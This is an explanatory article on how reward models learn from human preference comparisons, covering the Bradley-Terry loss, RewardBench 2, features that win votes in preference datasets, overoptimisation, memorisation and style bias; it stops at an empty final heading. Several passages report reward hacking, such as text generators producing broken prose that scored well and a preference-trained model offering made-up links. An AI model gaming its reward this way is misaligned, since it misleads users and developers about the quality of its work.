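# What Reward Models Learn from Human Preferences

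## How a reward model is trained on human comparisons

A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to predict how much people would like that response. Developers train it on comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer, and the model learns to give that response the higher score. After training, developers use the scores in place of human judgments to train chat assistants, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to choose among several answers an assistant has written.

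One reason for the substitution is that nobody knows how to write down good behaviour as a formula. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walking robot, whose designers add up rewards for staying upright and moving forward and subtract a penalty for effort. Even there, a poor formula can lead to reward hacking, in which the system collects reward without doing what its designers wanted. A formula for good text is harder to write. Researchers once rewarded text generators for sharing words with a reference text, and Gehrmann recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) that the generators began to produce broken prose that scored well. A person can say which of two answers is better without a formula.

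The other reason is volume. LMArena runs a website where visitors vote between anonymous answers from two models. In 2024 it compared nine reward models, as its paper *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes. Each reward model picked the best response to each of 8,000 prompts, from a pool of 128,000 responses in total. In the same experiment, people cast 12,190 votes on the resulting assistants.

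### From a prompt to a score

The RLHF Book, an online textbook, describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first take a language model that only continues text and fine-tune it on questions and answers until it replies to what a user asks. They then collect human comparisons and train a reward model on them. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

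Developers start with prompts that resemble real use. For each prompt, they sample two or more responses, often from different models, and ask a person which is better. This produces a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, a response labeled "chosen" and a response labeled "rejected". A language model can also supply the labels, and large datasets usually mix human and model labels.

The reward model normally starts as a copy of the question-answering model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long vector of numbers for each, which it ordinarily uses to predict the next token. Developers add a small layer that reduces the last token's vector to a single number. The network still has everything else it learned about language when training on comparisons begins, and this affects how well it judges answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues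 (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained reward models from several starting points and found that those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, part of a model family that is strong at mathematics, judged mathematics better than those built on Llama models ten times the size.

In the RLHF step, the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. This cycle repeats many times, usually with a penalty that keeps the policy close to where it started. Best-of-n is a simpler method that uses the same score but involves no training. It draws *n* responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

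### The Bradley-Terry formula

A choice between two responses is not yet a number. To get from one to the other, developers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B to the same prompt. Then

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

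The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability comes to 1. Training then adjusts the network to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs, the loss

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.2. The difference is 0.8, so the model assigns a probability of 0.69 to a person choosing A. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.37. If the person chooses B, which has a probability of 0.31, the loss is 1.17 and training changes the two scores more. Adding 5 to both scores gives 7.0 and 6.2, but the difference is still 0.8, so the probabilities and losses stay the same.

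The comparisons teach the model only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt. A developer could add 5 to every score for one prompt and subtract 100 from every score for another without changing the loss. A poem that scores 7.0 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer about tax law that scores 3.0, and it may not even be good.

The difference between two responses' scores reflects how people's votes split, not how strongly they felt. If seven people in ten choose response A over response B, the loss is lowest when A scores about 0.85 higher, because the sigmoid of 0.85 is about 0.7. A faint preference that everyone shares therefore produces a wider gap than strong preferences that split people evenly.

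Giving each response a single score also forces a consistent ranking. If people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, no three scores can reproduce all three choices, because the three differences sum to zero and so can't all be positive. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists such cycles among the ways real preferences break the assumptions behind a scalar reward. It also lists that preferences drift while people are labelling, depend on context and framing, and have many dimensions that the method reduces to one number.

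The label records which response the person chose, but not why. Suppose response A is correct, polite and set out in numbered steps, while response B is wrong, curt and written as one long paragraph. The person chose A because it was correct, but a network could lower its loss on this pair by raising its score for either correctness or numbered steps. Only pairs in which a response has one of these properties without the other can distinguish a network that rewards correctness from one that rewards numbered steps.

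### Accuracy, and how far people agree

Researchers usually test a reward model on preference pairs held out from training, counting how often it gives the chosen response the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%. When the labels are human votes, a model cannot reach 100% because people disagree with each other.

How much people disagree depends on what they are judging. Gehrmann cites SEAHORSE, a collection of more than 100,000 human judgments of summaries, where the agreement rate was 73% on whether a summary is attributable to the article it summarises. That question is fairly factual. Which of two chat replies is better is often more subjective, so there is little reason to expect more agreement on it. If 73% is the rate at which two people make the same choice, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual vote between 73% and 84% of the time. It would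 be 73% if people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if they split 84 to 16 on every pair.

Measured accuracies on human votes have been even lower. The best reward model of 2024 matched 66.6% of the votes on the harder prompts in LMArena's set of 16,038 votes. Some of the shortfall must come from noise in the votes and some from the model's own error, but the two cannot be separated using the accuracy figure alone.

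Labellers also make more useful comparisons when they have guidelines and research tools. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of openly available reward models, compared several ways of collecting labels. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the resulting model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. Labels from annotators who could also consult guidelines, search engines and strong language models raised it by 3.2 points. In the training data, a label looks the same whether the annotator researched it or chose quickly.

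High accuracy is only useful if training with the reward model's scores produces a better assistant, and whether it does depends a good deal on the choice of test pairs. LMArena trained a model with each of its nine reward models and let visitors vote on the results. Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted those votes better than the other measures it tried on the same data. But in the project's research paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found that among top reward models, scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with performance after RLHF.

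### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built a successor, RewardBench 2, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. In five of its six domains, the reward model scores four responses, of which exactly one is right, so guessing gets 25%. Depending on the domain, the labels come from checking programs, majority answers, written criteria, the joint verdict of two language models, or responses deliberately generated to be off-topic, rather than from crowd votes. The team also checked much of the result by hand. A model with a high score is therefore good at spotting the correct or appropriate response, which is not quite the same as predicting what a crowd would pick.

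| Domain | Prompts | What sets the right response apart | Score of the standard 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the correct answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or declines as the criteria for that request require | 96.7 |
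| Focus | 495 | It answers the question the user asked | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Several answers are right, and all should outscore every wrong one | 81.2 |

The highest published scores are in the mid-eighties. The model in the table averages 84.1, and an experimental version with more training data reaches 86.5. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, got 85.0 with a language model that consults rubrics and tools before writing out its judgment, and 86.0 when it also had reference material for the individual example. Progress among small scalar models has been slow. When Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for the best open scalar model with at most 8 billion parameters, the highest on the leaderboard was still the Skywork model from the previous year. It got 87.6% of the items right with Ties left out, compared with 73.2% for a general-purpose language model four times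 its size that had to pick the best response.

Benchmark scores predict how well a reward model will do in best-of-n selection better than they predict how well it will do in RLHF. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses per prompt on seven standard tests, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Very weak ones did worse, but models that scored between about 50 and 68 on the benchmark produced almost equally good policies, and some of the top scorers produced poor ones. The poor results occurred when the reward model and the policy started from different fine-tuned models, even two that shared a base model, or when the reward model had learned from a different mix of prompts.

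A high score also does not carry over to every kind of judgment. Chen and colleagues report results on a test of how well a reward model ranks responses by compliance with instructions. The same Skywork model averages 0.13 and their own system averages 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference ranking and 0 is none.

### Overoptimisation

A test on held-out pairs uses responses chosen without the reward model's scores, whereas RLHF and best-of-n use those scores to select responses. This selection favours the model's mistakes, because if the model overrates some trait, responses with the most of that trait tend to be selected. With enough optimisation, the score keeps rising while quality as people would judge it levels off or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

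The classic study of this effect is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised against the smaller models. The large model's scores for the outputs rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

Better reward models seem to delay the point at which further optimization makes responses worse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tested its models with best-of-n on five sets of problems with checkable answers. Accuracy kept improving as *n* grew for every model on every set, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on a set of graduate-level science questions. This is encouraging, but choosing among a fixed pool of responses applies far less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning, where the policy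 can move towards text that no ordinary sample would contain. LMArena's results suggest that this pressure does its damage in the categories of prompt where a reward model is weakest, because performance in those categories predicted the trained assistant's success better than average performance did.

A reward model's accuracy doesn't show what its scores are based on. LMArena's comparison included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel that, as its name implies, judges responses by length. It matched 59.8% of the human votes on hard prompts, not far behind the best reward model's 66.6%, but did slightly worse than chance on pairs with a verifiably correct answer. A reward model trained on the same votes could also learn to rely on length and still score fairly well when tested on similar votes.

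Even a reward model near the top of RewardBench 2 can predict human preferences poorly in a new setting. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested one such model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, on 291 human comparisons between a response that drew on an assistant's stored memories of the user and one that did not. People preferred the response with memories 45.0% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher 81.1% of the time. The model's overall accuracy was 52.9%, below the 55.0% it would have reached by always picking the response without memories. When the memories were deleted from its input and the responses were left unchanged, it scored the response with memories higher only 19.6% of the time. A score can predict choices well on one set of pairs and still depend on the wrong features, so evaluating a reward model requires finding out which features affect its score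 and whether people meant to reward them.

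## Which features of a response win votes in preference datasets

A reward model learns from patterns in its labels, so researchers can look for those patterns before training one. They have usually picked a feature in advance, such as length or politeness, and checked whether people tended to choose responses that had it, but this misses any feature they didn't think to check. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that first lists the ways paired responses differ, then tests which differences are associated with being chosen.

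They applied it to seven public datasets. One holds the votes of LMArena's visitors, who also write the prompts. HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2022 for training helpful and harmless assistants, holds about 169,000 comparisons by 115 annotators. For PRISM, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, largely about values and controversial subjects. For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A fifth dataset pairs Reddit comments and treats the one with far more upvotes as chosen. The last two are PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrates on safety, and the preference data used to train Tulu 3, an open assistant.

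### From two responses to a list of features

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Movva and colleagues computed an embedding of 1,536 numbers for each response in a pair and subtracted one embedding from the other. The subtraction largely removes what the two responses share, such as their topic, and the remainder reflects how they differ.

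The remainder is still 1,536 numbers with no obvious meaning. To break it up, the team trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few recurring patterns. For responses A and B with embeddings e(A) and e(B), it learns to approximate

e(A) − e(B) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂.

Each d is a fixed pattern that the network learns from the whole dataset, and each z is the strength of that pattern in one pair. Only about four of the 32 z values can be nonzero for any pair, so each pattern tends to represent one kind of difference that people can recognise. If feature 7 tracks emojis, then z₇ is positive when A has more of them, negative when B has more, and zero when the pair doesn't differ in that way.

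The language model GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of the feature, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, a smaller model marks which response in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. The team keeps a feature only if these marks correlate with its z values. About 20 of the 32 features per dataset passed, compared with about five when the team replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising such data.

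Using 32 features is a compromise. Increasing the number to 128 produced more near-duplicates and did not improve predictions of people's choices. But in the Community Alignment dataset, it also raised the number of distinct, well-described features from 24 to 72, so a list drawn from 32 features leaves out real differences.

Only the last step uses the votes. For each feature, the team fitted

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + βz + γℓ),

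where ℓ is the difference in word count between the two responses. The term γℓ absorbs the part of the choice that length predicts, so β measures how the feature goes with being chosen when the responses are equally long. To make β easier to read, Movva and colleagues convert it to a change in win rate. In LMArena, for example, headings, lists and bold type go with a win rate 19 percentage points higher, and pairs differ in this respect 45% of the time.

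### The choice of responses limits what people can express

The first two steps don't require votes. They identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the features on which paired responses differ. Expressed preferences are the features that also predict which response people chose. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, and both responses offer secular comfort. Some people would have liked a reply that drew on their faith, but their votes can't show this because neither response does so.

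PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the features that win votes depend on where the responses come from. Both projects asked people to start conversations about their values. In PRISM, up to four models answered the opening prompt independently, and many of the features concern whether a response engages with the subject. For example, some responses to questions about abortion give substantive information, while others decline to discuss it. In Community Alignment, one model wrote several responses together, following an instruction to represent diverse values. Those responses are fairly uniform in style but differ in what they recommend, such as luxury versus budget travel, or practical steps versus a change of mindset.

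Zhang and colleagues tested whether the difference matters for training. They used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values stress economic and physical security. When they drew four independent responses from a model, on average 15% of the sets contained a response with traditional values and 30% contained one with survival values. Asking the model for four diverse responses at once raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

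In one experiment, GPT-4o chose between responses to PRISM's prompts according to a single value, such as tradition, and its choices were used to fine-tune models. With PRISM's original responses, the tuned models beat the untuned ones on that value only about as often as chance. With more diverse responses to the same prompts, they won about 70–90% of the time. The same judge applied the same rule in both cases, so the improvement came from the responses. The experiment did not use a separately trained reward model, but one trained on the original pairs would also lack the comparisons that the diverse responses provided.

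However, a model told to represent diverse values may bring a value into a question that did not call for one. In Community Alignment, responses that give concrete suggestions have a win rate 36 points higher than those that turn the question into an ethical or social critique. The low win rate of responses that mention sustainability, examined in a later section, probably has a similar cause.

When a dataset draws responses from many models, which model wrote each response becomes another cue. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on both datasets and looked for the properties of a response pair that best predicted how well the reward models judged it. In PRISM, the best predictor was which models had written the two responses. The reward models never saw the models' names, so they must have relied on traces of each model's style.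 The reward models performed worse when the same model had written both responses, especially on pairs from their own training data.

### How much of the signal a few features carry

To see how much the features capture, Movva and colleagues predicted people's choices from all of a pair's z values together and compared these predictions with those of a reward model fine-tuned on the same dataset. They measured both with AUC (area under the curve). Given one random pair in which people chose response A and another in which they chose response B, AUC is the probability that the predictor gives A a higher chance of winning in the first pair than in the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

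| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Fine-tuned reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

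On average, a few features per pair recover about two thirds of what a reward model with three billion parameters can predict. In LMArena they recover 93% of it, but the reward model's own AUC there is only 0.716, so neither the features nor the reward model explains most of the variation in the votes.

HH-RLHF is the exception, and most of its gap remains even without compressing the embeddings into 32 features. The full embeddings reach an AUC of only 0.647, against 0.789 for the reward model. They describe the responses without the prompt, and response quality seems to depend more on the prompt in HH-RLHF than in the other datasets. Appending an embedding of the prompt did not help, but adding terms for combinations of prompt and response raised the AUC to 0.674.

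The team also compared the features with people's own reasons. Annotators for Community Alignment often wrote down why they had chosen a response, and the autoencoder was not given these explanations. A language model checked 5,000 of them against the four features most active in each pair. At least one feature matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The model counted a match whenever the explanation and the feature concerned the same subject, even if the annotator liked something the feature described as absent. The test therefore supports the claim that the features describe things people notice when choosing, but it is weaker evidence that the regression has the direction of each preference right.

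Three machine learning researchers from outside the team rated 47 of the most predictive features. By the median rating, all 47 were clear enough to apply to a response, and 41 were useful for understanding what people prefer.

### Where the datasets agree and disagree

Across the datasets, people repeatedly choose direct, on-topic answers, and they choose structured formatting over paragraphs of prose. In Community Alignment, using prose in place of lists is associated with a win rate 48 points lower. On Reddit, concise and direct advice is associated with a win rate 31 points higher. The evidence on formatting is less uniform than the evidence on directness, since none of the 24 well-described features in HH-RLHF concerns lists or headings. The responses in HH-RLHF come from early assistants, which probably wrote mostly plain text and so gave annotators little formatting to choose between.

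Most other preferences are specific to particular datasets, and some reverse between datasets. Each autoencoder has its own features, so Movva and colleagues wrote twelve general ones to compare datasets directly. A language model then marked which response showed more of each feature in 10,000 pairs per dataset. Responses with flippant jokes tend to win on Reddit and LMArena but lose in HH-RLHF. An informal tone does well in LMArena but has the largest negative effect of the twelve features in PRISM. Reddit users favour responses that take a critical stance and stress harms, while Community Alignment's annotators disfavour them. The datasets also conflict on whether to refuse unethical requests, which a later section covers.

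These reversals may reflect differences in setting rather than opposite tastes between the groups. PRISM asked each participant for six conversations, two of them about personal values and two about something controversial. A person who enjoys jokes elsewhere may not want one about abortion or religion. Reddit upvotes come from the person who asked and from others reading for interest or amusement. The comparison held length constant but not the prompts, so it cannot separate the effect of the people from that of the setting.

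### What happens when developers mix the datasets

Developers commonly pool such datasets to train one reward model. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of one mixture, RLHFlow. Of its roughly 796,000 pairs, 115,396 come from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and 93,301 from Reddit.

When two such sources have clear but opposite preferences, a reward model trained on both with the Bradley-Terry loss could learn almost no preference. Suppose jokes raise a response's win rate to 60% in the Reddit pairs and lower it to 40% in the HH-RLHF pairs, and that jokes are equally common in both. Jokes would then win about 49% of the time across the two sets. A reward model that could not tell the sources apart would minimise its loss by giving jokes a score difference of only about −0.04.

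A reward model takes the prompt as input, and a Reddit post looks different from a request to an assistant. The model could therefore learn to reward jokes after one kind of prompt and penalise them after the other. This would fit the training data well, but it is unclear whether the model would reward or penalise jokes after a new prompt that resembles both kinds. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or influence a model in unexpected ways. If developers list the conflicts before combining the data, they can at least decide which preference they want.

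### Inverse Constitutional AI

An earlier method looks for patterns in the votes by asking a language model to explain them. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this. It starts with the judgments and searches for a short list of principles that would reproduce them.

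Their algorithm shows a language model one pair of responses at a time and the choice people made, and prompts it to generate principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. For each pair, a language model then uses every remaining principle to vote for one response, or marks the principle as irrelevant. The algorithm discards principles that don't help reproduce people's choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

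A language model already shares many human preferences, so it could reproduce people's choices without a constitution. To test whether a constitution adds information about the labels, Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs with human votes, and derived a constitution from half of the pairs. On the other half, the model agreed with the reversed labels 61% of the time with the constitution and 34% without it, so the constitution added information.

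The method also finds conflicts between datasets. A principle that favours neutrality over providing information matched 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 41% in data from Chatbot Arena, LMArena's earlier name. A principle that favours numbered lists matched 72% in PRISM and 62% in Chatbot Arena. These figures do not control for length, and responses with numbered lists may be longer.

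Movva and colleagues compared their autoencoder method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, using each method's top ten features per dataset. With length held constant, 43 of the autoencoder's 50 features predicted choices to a statistically significant degree, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When they put both sets into one regression, 34 of the autoencoder's features and 21 of Inverse Constitutional AI's remained significant. Inverse Constitutional AI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its features remained significant in the joint regression, compared with four of the autoencoder's.

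The top ten principles that Inverse Constitutional AI produced for LMArena missed the dataset's preference for formatting. Findeis and colleagues had found a related preference in the same source, but they did it by generating 400 candidate principles and picking out the suspicious ones by hand. Inverse Constitutional AI tends to produce broad principles, while the autoencoder tends to produce more specific features. Inverse Constitutional AI also does not try to list differences that have no effect on the vote, so it cannot show what a dataset can measure.

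*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a related tool, starts from a list of known traits and uses a language model to mark which response in each pair shows more of each trait. A trait's score, which runs from −1 to 1, is the agreement between these marks and people's votes, corrected for chance and multiplied by the share of pairs in which the trait applied. On general Chatbot Arena data, structured formatting scored highest at 0.17, followed by verbosity at 0.16, while conciseness scored −0.09. Movva and colleagues also found a preference for formatting when they controlled for length, so it is unlikely to be only a preference for longer answers.

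### Correlation, and the questions left out

These methods find features that correlate with being chosen, but they don't show that people chose a response because of the feature. Stronger models may use more headings and also give better advice, so headings could predict votes even if voters didn't care about them. The single-feature regressions do not control for the quality of the advice or for which model wrote it.

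A model can still learn such a feature. The interpretability company Goodfire gives an example from direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. After this training, a model had learned to produce text that looked like useful links. It offered many more links when asked for resources on sensitive topics, and the addresses were almost always made up.

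Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, before their analysis. They reasoned that correctness might dominate the votes on those questions and that text embeddings are unlikely to represent it. Their win rates therefore describe advice, opinion and conversation in English, and cannot show how much formatting or directness matters compared with correctness. *Feedback Forensics* did measure factual correctness, which scored 0.11 on the Chatbot Arena data, below formatting and verbosity. That figure may understate how much correctness mattered to the voters, because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can detect a bulleted list more reliably than a factual error.

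## How training turns patterns in the labels into a score

Labels don't record why people chose a response, so the reward model can lower its Bradley-Terry loss by using any feature that helps predict their choices. A feature that is easy to detect, such as a confident tone, can get more weight than the quality developers asked annotators to judge.

### A worked example with tone and correctness

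Suppose that in every pair of answers in a dataset, one is correct and the other wrong, and one is confident and the other hesitant. Tone and correctness vary independently, so the confident answer is correct in half of the pairs. Annotators choose at random in 10% of the pairs. In the rest, they judge by correctness 30% of the time and by tone 70%.

A confident correct answer then beats a hesitant wrong one in all of the non-random labels and half of the random ones, or 95% of the total. A confident wrong answer beats a hesitant correct one in the 70% of non-random labels where annotators judge by tone and in half of the random ones, or 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.05 = 68% of the total.

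Now let a reward model use both features:

r(A) − r(B) = w₁ × tone + w₂ × correctness,

where tone is +1 if A is the confident answer and −1 if B is, and correctness works the same way. The loss is lowest when the sigmoid of the score difference equals the observed win rate, so

w₁ + w₂ = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

w₁ − w₂ = ln(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75.

The solution is a weight of 1.85 for tone and 1.10 for correctness. If the model cannot detect correctness, it can fit only the confident answer's overall win rate of 81.5%, the average of 95% and 68%. Tone then gets a weight of 1.48.

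The table compares these two models with one that detects only correctness. The last column covers the case where each model picks the best of four answers from a policy whose answers are correct half the time and, independently, confident half the time.

| What the reward model detects | Weight on tone | Weight on correctness | Average loss | Votes matched | Best-of-4 answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
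| Tone and correctness | 1.85 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 81.5% | 74% |
| Tone only | 1.48 | – | 0.48 | 81.5% | 50% |
| Correctness only | – | 0.55 | 0.66 | 63.5% | 94% |

The model that is best at finding correct answers has the highest loss and matches the fewest votes. The other two always score the confident answer higher, so they match exactly the same votes, even though correctness affects only one model's scores. A developer who looked only at accuracy on held-out votes could not tell these two apart, and would reject the model that is best at finding correct answers.

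In this example, tone gains weight because annotators judge by it. The two weights would be equal if they checked correctness half the time. But tone can also gain weight when every annotator ignores it. Suppose annotators check correctness for every label except the random 10%, and the confident answer is correct in 80% of pairs. A model that can detect correctness would give tone no weight. The confident answer would win 77% of the time, so a model that can't detect correctness would give tone a weight of 1.21. More careful annotators would fix the problem in the original example but not in this one, which requires a model that is better at judging correctness or more pairs in which the confident answer is wrong.

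### What reward models memorise

A large network can also lower its loss by memorising individual pairs. To separate memorised pairs from general rules, Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of PRISM, which has about 58,000 pairs, and did the same with about 137,000 English-language pairs from Community Alignment. Each pair appeared in 20 of the subsets and was absent from the other five. They always left out all of an annotator's pairs together, so that a model could not learn a person's tastes from one pair and apply them to another. For each pair, they then computed

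memorisation = average probability given to the person's choice when the pair was in training − the same average when it was held out.

If models assign the labelled choice a probability of 0.95 when trained on the pair and 0.60 when trained without it, the pair's memorisation is 0.35. Memorisation is near zero for a pair that the models predict well in both cases, because they can predict its label from a general rule.

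The team described each response by 84 features, such as its length, politeness and emotional tone. Language models annotated most of these features. The team added the datasets' information about annotators and conversations, then trained a small network to predict the three quantities from the differences between responses. The network explained 56% of the variation in performance on training pairs in PRISM and 63% in Community Alignment. It explained 39% and 33% of the variation in memorisation, respectively.

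The models used much of their capacity on pairs where people had a clear preference. PRISM's participants rated every response from 1 to 100. The models did better on training pairs with wider gaps between the two ratings, but the gap made little difference on held-out pairs, so pairs that were easy for the people who labelled them were not much easier for the models to predict. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since a good reward model would use general rules for obvious cases and save memorisation for close or controversial ones. They suggest that the loss encourages it, because widening the score gap on a pair that the model already gets right still lowers the loss a little. In PRISM, the training objective also used the ratings, which may have produced some of the effect. Community Alignment has no ratings, so the team estimated the gaps from other annotators' choices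 and found the same pattern.

The reward models also relied on patterns that came from how each dataset was made. In PRISM, they learned which language models people tend to like and favoured text in those models' styles. They applied this rule to new pairs and memorised the exceptions they saw in training. When a person had rejected the response from the more popular model, the reward models did moderately worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on new ones.

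In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people joined in a second wave of recruitment that aimed to include more people with that level of education. The team found no difference in their English proficiency or choice of topics, and concluded that the models had memorised this group's prompts and preferences. Alternatively, the group may have different tastes, and the models may have had too few examples to learn them.

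Finally, the models overused simple rules about length and compliance. On held-out pairs, they predicted the person's choice well when it was the longer, more complex response and poorly when it was the shorter one. They could learn the exceptions in training but still applied the rule to new pairs. Brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word, were typical of the most memorised pairs in PRISM. Similarly, the models had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal to compliance.

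Verhoeven and colleagues built these reward models on a language model with only 1 billion parameters, whereas widely used ones often have 8 billion or more. A smaller check with a 3-billion-parameter model, which held out each pair only twice, gave strongly correlated results and almost the same ranking of features. The team also trained for three passes through the data, although performance on held-out pairs peaked after one. A developer who stopped there would probably see less memorisation. The models do worse when people choose a short response, but length itself may not be the cause, since short responses differ from long ones in other ways.

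### How much the opening of a response reveals

A shallow cue may appear in only part of a response. If asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, an assistant may answer in the first sentence and then justify its answer, so a reward model could often judge the response from that sentence alone. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested this by cutting off the end of every response in three preference datasets. They trained reward models on the shortened responses, starting from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and measured the models' accuracy on the original RewardBench.

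| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork preferences | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow mixture | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |

Discarding half of every response barely lowered overall accuracy, and with the RLHFlow data it raised it. But the effect varied widely between kinds of prompt. With the Skywork data, cutting responses to 40% of their length raised accuracy on reasoning from 70% to 81% but lowered it on ordinary chat from 81% to 70%. The second half of a response therefore contains information about chat quality, and the reward model used it.

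In another test, the team trained separate reward models on UltraFeedback's labels for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Average accuracy was 88% with full responses and 70.5% with only the first tenth. The first tenth can show whether the assistant has agreed to help, how it formats its answer and how sure it sounds, but it is rarely enough to check whether the full response is truthful.

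These results mean that the labels do little to make a reward model use anything after the opening, though a model trained on full responses may still use their endings. Responses that open well tend to end well, so the opening can predict the label even if annotators read everything. Direct preference optimization also seems to act mostly on the opening. Qi and colleagues compared a model trained this way with the model it started from and found that their predictions differed most at the first tokens and much less later on.

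### Sensitivity to particular models' writing styles

Verhoeven and colleagues found reliance on model identity in small reward models that they had trained themselves. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for it in five existing ones, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. Their measure uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text. For a response y to a prompt x, let s_m(x, y) be the log-probability under model m, divided by the length of the response in bytes. Then

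style similarity to m = s_m(x, y) − median of s_p(x, y) over the other models p.

The subtraction is needed because every model gives common phrases a high probability. A positive value means the response is more typical of model m than of the other models.

The team computed this for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 4,800 responses written by 24 different models, then correlated it with each reward model's scores. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the styles of some individual models. Squaring these larger correlations gives a rough estimate that a single model's style is associated with 4–16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks responses.

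Fein and colleagues interpret this as style contaminating the score, but their comparison doesn't hold quality constant. If one model writes better answers, text that resembles its output will tend to be better too, so even a perfect reward model would show a correlation. The scores also come from 2,400 different prompts, so differences in average score between prompts could affect the result.

Malik and colleagues compared how different reward models rank the same responses, so the quality of the responses can't explain differences between the rankings. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same held for Qwen and Tulu. This preference was slight but statistically significant. Training data also contributed, because reward models trained on Tulu's preference data favoured Tulu's responses more than those trained on Skywork's data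 did. A reward model may therefore overrate a policy from its own family.

### Whether the score depends on the prompt

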